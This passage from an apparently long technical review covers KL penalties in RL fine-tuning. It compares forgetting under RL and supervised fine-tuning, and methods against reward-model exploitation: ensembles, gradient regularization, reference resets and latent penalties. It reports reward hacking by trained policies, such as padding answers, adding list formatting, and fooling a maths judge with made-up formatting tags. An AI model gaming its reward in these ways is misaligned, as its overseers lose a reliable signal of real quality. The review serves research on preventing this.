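Training language models hundreds of times takes too much compute, so the researchers also built a toy task, ParityMNIST. A small network is shown a handwritten digit and outputs a digit, and any answer of the right parity counts as correct. They first trained the network on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then on digits alone, and checked how well it still recognized clothing. Across about 500 results per method, forgetting followed the same curve against KL whether the network was trained with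 reinforcement learning or with supervised fine-tuning on either of two sets of labels.

A quadratic in KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models. The researchers attributed the lower figure to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. In the toy task, the size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58% of the variance, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activations explained at most about 55%.

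The predictor of forgetting is the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, while the usual penalty is the reverse. In the toy task, reverse KL predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R-squared of 0.93, so the direction alone doesn't justify dismissing the usual penalty.

### Equal accuracy, different drift

Two models can be equally accurate on a new task but have drifted from the reference by very different amounts. Suppose the original ParityMNIST network, shown an even digit, gives each of the five even answers a probability of 0.18 and each odd answer 0.02. After training, one network gives each even answer 0.198 and each odd answer 0.002. Another gives the answer "0" a probability of 0.982 and every other answer 0.002. Both are right 99% of the time, but the forward KL from the original is 0.14 nats for the first network and 3.2 for the second.

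Shenfeld and colleagues used this freedom to test their explanation. They took the original network's probabilities for the correct answers and rescaled them to sum to one, which gives the closest distribution to the original that is always right. They then drew training labels from it. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as that network had. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to output than on which algorithm trains it.

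They also offer a reason why reinforcement learning finds solutions close to the original model. When the reward is 1 or 0, each update raises the probability of correct responses that the model already produces. They prove that, under idealized conditions that real networks don't satisfy exactly, this process ends at the policy that, among those that are always correct, has the smallest reverse KL from the original model.

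The formula for the KL-penalized optimum gives the same endpoint as beta approaches zero. Every correct response earns the same reward, so the penalty affects how often the policy is correct but not the relative odds of different correct responses. In the earlier example, the original policy is right 30% of the time, so the endpoint has a reverse KL of $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.2 nats. A beta of 0.5 cuts this to 0.45 nats but leaves the policy wrong 24% of the time. In this idealized case, reinforcement learning without a penalty already reaches the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original, and a penalty can reduce drift further only by lowering accuracy.

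### A weaker correlation in other experiments

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison at about the same time, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering the general-knowledge questions in MMLU, or playing Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then measured forgetting on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety tests. GRPO again caused far less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. On Countdown, GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised it by 25.5 points with a loss of 36.4 elsewhere.

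Drift predicted forgetting only moderately. The correlation across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variance. For the two small models with listed figures, GRPO always had the least drift and the least forgetting. But when two kinds of supervised fine-tuning were compared, one using the model's own initial answers and the other using a larger model's, the version with the larger KL forgot less in four of six comparisons. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on MMLU, using its own answers led to a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while using the larger model's answers led to a KL of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points.

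How far a model could drift without forgetting also varied greatly by task. The smallest Llama model drifted by 70.6 when trained on Countdown with GRPO, but forgot nothing. When it learned MMLU from its own answers, it drifted by only 39.3 and lost 34.6 points. Pooling such different tasks lowers the correlation, so 0.52 isn't directly comparable with the fits in *RL's Razor*. The variation across tasks does suggest that a developer can't reuse one task's drift limit for another.

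Papers from 2026 also disagree. *GFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning produced the largest KL and severe forgetting, while GRPO produced little of either, and it then used KL as a proxy for forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes this relation in its theory. By contrast, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* found that a model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than the supervised one, even though it had drifted further. That test is less direct because the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model and the researchers measured KL on the old tasks, not the new one.

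### Why a good predictor can be a poor lever

Drift measured after training can predict forgetting even if a KL penalty during training does little to prevent it. In a simple causal model, choices such as the learning rate determine how the parameters change. Those changes cause drift on the new task, and they also alter the model's answers on old tasks, which leads to forgetting. Drift and forgetting rise together because they share this cause, although drift has no direct effect on forgetting in this model. A penalty on drift therefore helps only if it prevents the parameter changes that damage old abilities.

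As an invented example, suppose training moves the parameters 3 units in a direction that changes answers on the new task and 4 units in directions that don't. If each unit lowers the score on old tasks by one point, the model loses 7 points. Halving the learning rate roughly halves both movements, so the model loses about 3.5 points instead. Across runs that differ only in learning rate, drift would predict forgetting perfectly. Now suppose a penalty halves only the movement that changes answers on the new task. Drift falls by the same amount, but the model still loses 5.5 points.

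Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why drift on a new task disrupts old abilities. In the toy task, updates that caused more drift also tended to point in the direction that worsened clothing recognition. This fits both the diagram and a direct effect of drift. Their training on the nearest correct labels is better evidence that lowering drift can help, since they deliberately changed the target and forgetting fell. But new labels change the whole course of training, and a penalty may not have the same effect. Their only runs with a penalty were one group in the toy task, with a coefficient of 0.1. They cite InstructGPT as a case where the KL term reduced forgetting, although varying beta there did not repair the losses on SQuAD and DROP.

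*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* tests both whether drift predicts forgetting and whether a KL penalty reduces it. When models learned from synthetic news articles, KL and forgetting rose together, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.54. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 had different effects on different models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it recovered about a quarter of the loss in instruction following and an eighth of the loss in mathematics, while barely reducing learning. For Llama-3.1-8B, it made instruction following slightly worse. For Qwen-2.5-3B, it prevented most of the forgetting, but accuracy on the new facts fell from 44.6% to 37.4%. On BioASQ, three of the four correlations between KL and forgetting were negative. Each is based on only six runs, but in this study drift did not consistently predict forgetting, and the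 penalty did not consistently reduce it.

In reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO at a beta of 0.05 with GRPO at zero. The two settings gave a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting for every model and task except Llama models learning to follow instructions. In their ablation, Lai and colleagues likewise found little difference on the trained tasks, though the MRCL runs, which had more forgetting to prevent, did benefit from a beta of 0.04.

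The relation can reverse when a developer controls forgetting in some other way. *CRAFT* (2026) trains a model on tasks in sequence and, after each one, keeps a smaller share of the update if the model has drifted further. Across 11 tasks, more drift went with less forgetting (a rank correlation of −0.65). *CRAFT* measured drift before discarding part of the update, so the measurement didn't reflect how much the final model had changed.

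### On-policy sampling, negative examples or learning rate

Both *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* trace the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy sampling, or training on responses the current model has just produced. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues found that responses from the initial model weren't enough, because the model soon moved away from them. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting, even with ordinary supervised updates.

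Another possibility is that reinforcement learning benefits from negative examples. GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, while supervised fine-tuning only imitates good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two factors on the chemistry questions. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of right and wrong answers written by other models, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found mostly consistent results with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that gives wrong answers no weight. REINFORCE forgot far less than supervised fine-tuning in most cases, but it usually learned less than GRPO. Negative examples therefore seem to help learning more than retention.

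A more serious problem for the on-policy explanation comes from a later paper, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. In it, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, changing only the learning rate and batch size of the supervised runs. The table shows the change in points on the new task, then the average change on other tasks.

| Model and new task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, lower settings | GRPO |
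|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared without any on-policy data. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model then learned too little. Joshi and colleagues also cut the batch size from 128 to 16 in three of the four cases, which gives the model eight times as many updates in the same number of passes. GRPO still did better overall on the smaller model, so on-policy sampling may still have some advantage there.

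These results are weaker evidence against a link between drift and forgetting, because a gentler supervised run might drift less, as *RL's Razor* would predict. They do conflict with that paper's claim that supervised fine-tuning can't reach high accuracy on the chemistry questions without substantial forgetting, which it reported for Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On the same chemistry dataset, Joshi and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 points elsewhere. The two teams used somewhat different benchmarks for forgetting, which may explain part of the disagreement.

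Learning rate is also a plausible common cause of drift and forgetting. A higher rate can increase both, and all the sweeps in *RL's Razor* varied it.

### How far apart the tasks are

Forgetting may also depend on how close the new task is to the old ones. When Chen and colleagues moved the new target further from the model's starting point in their bell-curve simulation, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found that image classifiers forgot more when the later task shared fewer classes with the first. These results fit Luo and colleagues' bound for old tasks, under which drift on the new task is a reliable guide to forgetting only when the old and new data are close.

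The source of the training answers also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used solutions written by Qwen3-32B to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Forgetting was much broader in Gemma. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that were not part of the training, the supervised Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. Answers from a related model are probably closer to what the student would have written, so learning them should require less drift.

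### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the source of the responses, the use of negative examples, the distance between tasks and the learning rate independently, and compare models with equal scores on the new task. If on-policy sampling protects old abilities only by limiting drift, its advantage should vanish among models that have drifted equally far, whereas a separate effect would leave some advantage. If the distance between tasks matters, the same drift should cause more forgetting when the tasks are further apart.

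Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) came closest to testing this in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained small models to match the token probabilities of larger teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They separately varied which model wrote the responses (student or teacher), the learning rate, and the direction of the KL divergence between student and teacher. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of which model wrote the responses. With forward KL, the higher rate increased forgetting without improving accuracy on the new tasks, which stayed between 71% and 73% at both rates.

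On-policy responses did help the students with harder versions of the arithmetic task. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and because the experiment used no reward, it can't rule out a role for negative examples. It is still the best evidence that learning rate accounts for much of the effect attributed to on-policy sampling in earlier comparisons.

Piskorz and colleagues didn't vary a penalty toward the original student, so testing how beta affects forgetting needs another experiment. For exploitation, the OpenAI researchers showed that runs with different betas followed the same curve of gold reward against drift. The equivalent test for forgetting would hold the learning rate fixed, vary beta, and plot losses on old tasks against drift on the new one. If the penalized runs followed the same curve as the unpenalized ones, using beta to reduce drift would reduce forgetting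 by the amount the curve predicts. If they lay above it, the penalty would reduce measured drift without protecting old abilities as much as the curve predicts.

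## Limiting exploitation by changing the reward or the optimizer

If something other than the KL penalty stopped a policy from exploiting its reward model, a developer could choose beta solely to preserve pretrained capabilities. Some methods combine several reward models so that one model's errors count for less. Others change how the policy updates, or penalize only the responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Researchers have mostly tested these methods by measuring gold rewards and win rates on the training task. These tests are informative about exploitation, but they reveal very little about whether the policy has forgotten other capabilities.

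### Combining several reward models

In a reward ensemble, $k$ reward models score the same response, and a rule turns their scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ into one training reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{mean:}\quad&\bar r=\tfrac1k\textstyle\sum_i r_i\\ \text{worst case:}\quad&\min_i r_i\\ \text{uncertainty-weighted:}\quad&\bar r-\lambda\,\tfrac1k\textstyle\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2\end{aligned}$$

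The last rule subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores, so it lowers the reward when the models' scores differ. The table shows each rule's result for invented scores from three models, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Exploits one model | 4.0, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
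| Exploits all three | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

Averaging still ranks the response that exploits one model above the good answer, because one score of 4.0 outweighs two low ones. The worst-case rule ranks the good answer higher, and so does the uncertainty-weighted rule when $\lambda$ is above about 0.16. None of these rules helps against the response that exploits all three models.

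Changing beta can't produce this reversal. With the mean rule, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of the one-model exploit against the good answer by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, and raising beta brings that factor closer to one but never below it. With the worst-case rule, the factor is $e^{-0.6/\beta}$, so training shifts the odds toward the good answer at every beta.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Each ensemble had five small reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

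In best-of-$n$ sampling, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization, even with 12,500 samples per prompt (about 8.4 nats). Taking the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules only reduced overoptimization. Adding a penalty with a beta of 0.01 eliminated it, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a beta of 0.2 for the same effect, and at that strength the policy learned much less.

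So an ensemble replaced most of the KL penalty's role in limiting exploitation, and beta could fall by a factor of 20. If rewards follow a normal distribution, drift at the optimum is proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so the lower beta would eventually permit 400 times as much drift, though a run of 3,000 PPO steps, as here, would stop well short of that. Coste and colleagues' main results don't test abilities outside the training task, so the effect on retention is unknown. The InstructGPT sweep suggests that the larger beta may not have protected much, while the MRCL runs suggest that it could have. Running a few standard benchmarks on both kinds of policy would be an easy way to find out.

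### Errors that every reward model shares

Reward models trained on the same preferences tend to make some of the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much this limits ensembles. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

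That variety improved results in best-of-$n$ summarization with the largest reward models. Single models gave an average win rate of 85.3% over the original policy, an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%. In reinforcement learning, the separately pretrained ensembles also gave the best trade-off between reward and KL, and gold reward fell least often with them.

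Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found only small differences between the rules, with the mean at or near the top. They also had to fix a problem with taking the minimum. A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. If one model scores everything five points lower than the others, the minimum is just that model's score. They therefore added a small term to the loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

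Even the most diverse ensembles left several exploits untouched:

- In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

In each case, all the reward models rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well close to the training data but underestimate it far away, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They regard ensembles as a complement to a KL penalty, not a replacement for it. They evaluated only the tasks they trained on, so their results don't show whether ensembles affect retention either.

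Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error costs. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1k+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

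When the errors have light, bell-curve-like tails and no constant bias, the highest score among $K$ responses overstates that response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance above. For 12,500 responses, the limit is $4.3\sigma$ with one model and $3.4\sigma$ with five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the five models' errors were independent, it would be $1.9\sigma$.

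Disagreement within the ensemble can't reveal the part of the error that all its models share. Suppose every model overrates long answers by one point. Accurate models would give the same scores if long answers really were one point better, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels or an answer checker, to tell the two cases apart. A single stronger judge isn't quite enough, because random noise in its scores looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside measures with unrelated errors.

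This is a problem for ensembles that share parts to save computation. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) put three small output layers on one shared network and used the lowest of the three scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this did about as well on gold reward as three separate reward models, while using less memory and time. The paper didn't test retention. Three output layers on one network have more in common than the models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles with shared pretraining, so I expect them to miss more of the shared exploits. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in the output layer.

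*RewardUQ* (2026) notes that ensembles remain the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Recent theory tends to keep the KL term alongside them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward score with a probability distribution, converts that distribution into one effective reward, and uses it in the standard KL-penalized objective. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the worst case over several DPO-style rewards and also subtracts beta times the KL divergence.

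### Gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward alone and change how the policy learns from it. Ideally they would subtract the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's current responses from the objective. But measuring that loss requires fresh preference labels, so they subtract the squared size of the gradient instead:

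$$J(\theta)-\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

Here $J$ is the expected proxy reward, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument that a small gradient goes with an accurate reward has three steps. First, penalizing the gradient steers training toward flat maxima, where small parameter changes barely change the reward. Second, small parameter changes produce slightly different responses, so at a flat maximum the proxy reward rarely jumps between similar responses. Third, if the true reward changes smoothly, any such jump must be an error in the proxy.

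They make the last step precise. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than $m$, but for a share $p$ of the response pairs the policy generates, the two responses are similar and their proxy rewards differ by more than $M$, where $M>m$. The reward model's loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(M)-\sigma(m)\big)^2\,p,$$

where $\sigma$ is now the function that turns a score difference into a probability. With $m=0.2$, $M=3$ and $p=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.03. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69, so this is a modest penalty unless such pairs are common.

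Computing the gradient of a squared gradient exactly would be expensive for a language model. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it with a finite difference:

1. Generate and score a batch of responses, and compute the gradient $g_1$ of the training loss.
2. Temporarily move the parameters a small distance along that gradient, to $\theta+\varepsilon g_1$, with $\varepsilon=0.001$.
3. Compute the gradient $g_2$ there, using the same responses.
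4. Return to $\theta$ and update with $g_1+\kappa\,(g_2-g_1)/\varepsilon$.

The correction is close to zero when the gradient hardly changes between the two points, and large when the gradient changes quickly because the surface is sharply curved. Computing the extra gradient raised the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in the mathematics runs, but this added little to the total time because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

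### Comparison with a tuned KL penalty

The main comparison used Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels for the reward models and judged the trained policies against reference answers. The search for the best strength of each penalty covered five values of beta for the two smaller models and two values for the largest. The table gives win rates.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
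|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| GRPO, no regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| GRPO, tuned KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| GRPO, KL with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| GRPO, gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty at every model size, mostly by small margins. In three repeats of the whole pipeline with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it led by 1.6 to 3.2 points. The larger gap of 6.4 points at 3 billion parameters comes from one run per method.

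The table also contains evidence for the KL penalty. All the reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, and the penalty still added about 4 to 9 points over no regularization. In OpenAI's sweep, by contrast, a KL penalty improved the gold reward no more than early stopping did. The two experiments differ in algorithm, models and reward, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

Gradient regularization had a larger advantage over a KL penalty when a weak language model graded mathematics answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school problems and used another of the same size as the judge. The judge had access to the correct answers but was still easy to exploit. Without regularization, the policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a similar run, a smaller policy raised the judge's score by adding excess brackets and made-up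 formatting tags. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. Neither penalty was tuned for this task, so a better KL coefficient might narrow the gap.

Replacing the judge with a rule-based checker left much less to exploit. The same model reached 72.9% with no regularization, 72.4% with the KL penalty and 75.7% with gradient regularization.

### From continuous actions to text

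The theory behind gradient regularization doesn't strictly apply to language models. It assumes that the policy chooses a point in a continuous space, with Gaussian noise around a mean action, but a language model chooses discrete tokens, and there is no obvious distance between two responses. The theory also assumes that the true reward is smooth, which is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

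The experiments fill part of this gap. In a summarization run, the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss on current responses fell together. In another, strong gradient regularization reduced the reward model's loss below its value at the start of training, which neither the KL penalty nor reference resets achieved. The gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the mathematics judge.

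A reward model can also be wrong over a wide, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might then favour the error, though they know of no reward with this property. I think the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found could be examples. If a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, each extra sentence may raise the score slightly, with no sudden jump for the gradient penalty to discourage.

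Gradient regularization doesn't limit how far the model moves from the original, and Ackermann and colleagues didn't test abilities outside the training task. Their closest evidence comes from splitting a harder mathematics test by difficulty. On the questions the original model found hardest, accuracy started at 11.7%. Without regularization, it rose to 15.2% after 250 steps and then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while with gradient regularization it rose to 16.2%. This shows better learning across the trained task, but accuracy never fell below the original model's, so there was no loss of pretrained ability for the method to prevent. Gradient regularization can replace the KL penalty for limiting exploitation, but nobody has shown that it can do so for preserving pretrained capabilities.

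### Reference resets

A reference reset keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. In theory this is equivalent to lowering beta. Each stage of training multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if every stage reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ stages is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

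Five stages with a beta of 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one long stage with a beta of 0.06.

In practice the two differed. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. Resetting the reference every 200 steps at a beta of 0.3 gave roughly the proxy reward that the theory predicts, but a much higher gold reward than a constant beta of 0.06. Resets raised the win rates of three models, from 62% to 78%, 69% to 76% and 54% to 70%, and left a fourth at about 82%. Gradually lowering beta while keeping the original reference also helped, but less.

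Their explanation is that the gradient shrinks late in each stage, after the reward has levelled off, so the policy settles in a flat region where the reward model is accurate. The next stage starts from there, and the new penalty keeps the policy nearby. But on general instructions, resets did only about as well as a tuned KL penalty at the two smaller sizes and worse at the largest.

Replacing the reference at each stage affects retention more than the strength of the penalty does. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, each stage at a beta of 0.3 moves the policy 5.6 nats from its current reference. After five stages the policy is 139 nats from the original model, because KL grows with the square of the shift in reward. The penalty only measures distance from the current reference, which never exceeds 5.6 nats. It still limits exploitation within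 each stage, but it no longer keeps the policy close to the model that had the pretrained abilities.

Other methods use resets for different reasons. ProRL, a 2025 method for long reasoning runs, resets the reference when the reward stops rising, to keep the KL term from overwhelming the reward. TR-DPO applies resets to DPO, but in Ackermann and colleagues' tests its win rates stayed within two points of ordinary DPO's. Elastic Reset instead keeps a running average of the policy's weights, periodically replaces the policy with that average, and restarts the average from the original model. Since this pulls the policy back toward its starting point, it might retain more of the pretrained capabilities than resetting the reference does. Ackermann and colleagues didn't compare the two, and they didn't measure retention for any reset method they ran.

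### Behaviour-supported regularization

A KL penalty treats every departure from the reference alike, including moves toward text that the reward model can score accurately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to penalize only text unlike the reward model's training data. Its reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in that data. If the policy picks a token that this output rules out in its context, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value. All other tokens keep their values, provided the policy picks no ruled-out tokens afterward.

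Such tokens are a useful warning sign that the proxy reward model may be wrong. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons with the original policy's answers when the response contained none of these tokens, but on only 58.1%, not far above chance, when it contained at least one.

Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. With their method the gold reward kept rising, while most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, eventually overoptimized. Their policy also drifted further from the original model than KL-penalized policies could without overoptimizing. An exploit written entirely in ordinary tokens could still succeed, and the researchers note that the method doesn't correct errors the reward model makes on familiar text.

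The greater freedom to drift helps against exploitation but may hurt retention, which their main experiments didn't measure. They do report that predicting tokens helps preserve language ability, but in the reward model rather than the policy.

### Penalties in the reward model's latent space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance inside the reward model rather than between token probabilities. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector, and its training loss discourages the vector from carrying information irrelevant to people's preferences. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking landed far from the original policy's responses in this space. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty proportional to

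$$\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $s$ is the vector for the new response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the original policy's responses. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, counts a move as large if the original responses rarely varied in that direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but as 5 along one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

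With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the latent penalty beat a KL penalty on 57% of helpfulness prompts, lost on 13% and tied on the rest. On harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was more common, it won 30% and lost 24%. Both policies were trained with the InfoRM reward model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. The method depends on InfoRM, because hacked responses didn't stand out as reliably in a standard reward model.

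Miao and colleagues also tested prompts from outside the training data, but they compared response quality and didn't check whether the policy had lost earlier abilities. The penalty may protect those abilities only weakly, because InfoRM is trained to discard information that the preference labels don't depend on. If the labels didn't depend on a model's French or arithmetic, the policy could lose either skill with little change in the distance that the penalty measures.

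## Retaining capabilities by training on earlier data

Reward ensembles and gradient regularization act only on the training task, so they don't directly preserve the model's other abilities. Replay helps preserve those abilities by mixing data from earlier training into the new training. It has its own data and coefficient, so a developer can strengthen retention without changing the KL coefficient, beta.

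### One update of PPO-ptx

Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT's version of replay PPO-ptx. As described earlier, it adds the log-probability of pretraining text, weighted by $\gamma$, to the usual KL-penalized objective. One update goes as follows:

1. The policy answers 512 customer prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
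2. The program splits the answers into eight groups of 64 and computes the PPO gradient for one group.
3. It takes eight pretraining passages for each of those answers, or 512 in all, computes the gradient of their log-probability and multiplies it by $\gamma$, which was 27.8.
4. It adds the two gradients and changes the parameters once.

Let $q$ be how often a certain word follows a given context in the pretraining data, and let $p$ be the probability the policy gives that word. On average, the pretraining term pushes the word's logit (its raw score) by $\gamma(q-p)$, which is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and grows in size as $p$ moves away from $q$. As an illustration, suppose $q$ is 0.9 and training on the task pushes the logit down with a constant strength of 2. The two pushes balance at $p=0.8$ if $\gamma$ is 20, and at $p=0.7$ if $\gamma$ is 10.

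InstructGPT used the Adam optimizer, which rescales steps by the recent size of the gradients. A larger $\gamma$ therefore mostly changes the direction of each step rather than its length, and gives the reward less influence on that direction. This may be why large values of $\gamma$ lowered the reward model's score in the InstructGPT sweep.

### A second KL penalty on general prompts

The retention term can also be a KL penalty with its own prompts and coefficient:

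$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[r]&-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\\&-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{gen}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big].\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{gen}}$ is a set of general prompts, $\pi_0$ is a frozen model that still has the abilities to be preserved, and $\lambda$ is the retention coefficient. Each penalty can use the KL direction and reference model that suit its purpose. In the earlier two-prompt example, a beta of about 0.8 worked best against exploitation, but keeping 85% accuracy on the other prompt required a beta of 2.2. With two penalties, the developer could leave beta at 0.8 and raise $\lambda$, as long as the network can change its answers to one prompt without changing its answers to the other.

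Replay needs text that exercises the old abilities, and the text has to be good because the policy learns to imitate it. The second penalty needs only prompts and a frozen model, which can generate the responses in advance. Training with a KL penalty already keeps one frozen model in memory, so using the same model for both adds little overhead. But the policy also keeps the frozen model's mistakes.

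*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses a similar design. One term penalizes changes on the policy's own task responses, but only at tokens where the reward gives no signal. The other trains the policy to imitate the initial model's answers to about 2,500 general prompts per round, which on average has the same gradient as a forward KL penalty. Both coefficients are 0.1. Both terms are meant for retention, so the design doesn't separate retention from exploitation. Every ten steps, the researchers also measure drift on 170 separate reference examples, a useful check that most of the experiments described so far lacked.

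CoKL, the method from *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, has more requirements: stored answers to the retention prompts from the reference policy, fresh answers to the same prompts from the current policy, and a program that can check answers to these prompts.

### Imitating old text or matching the old model

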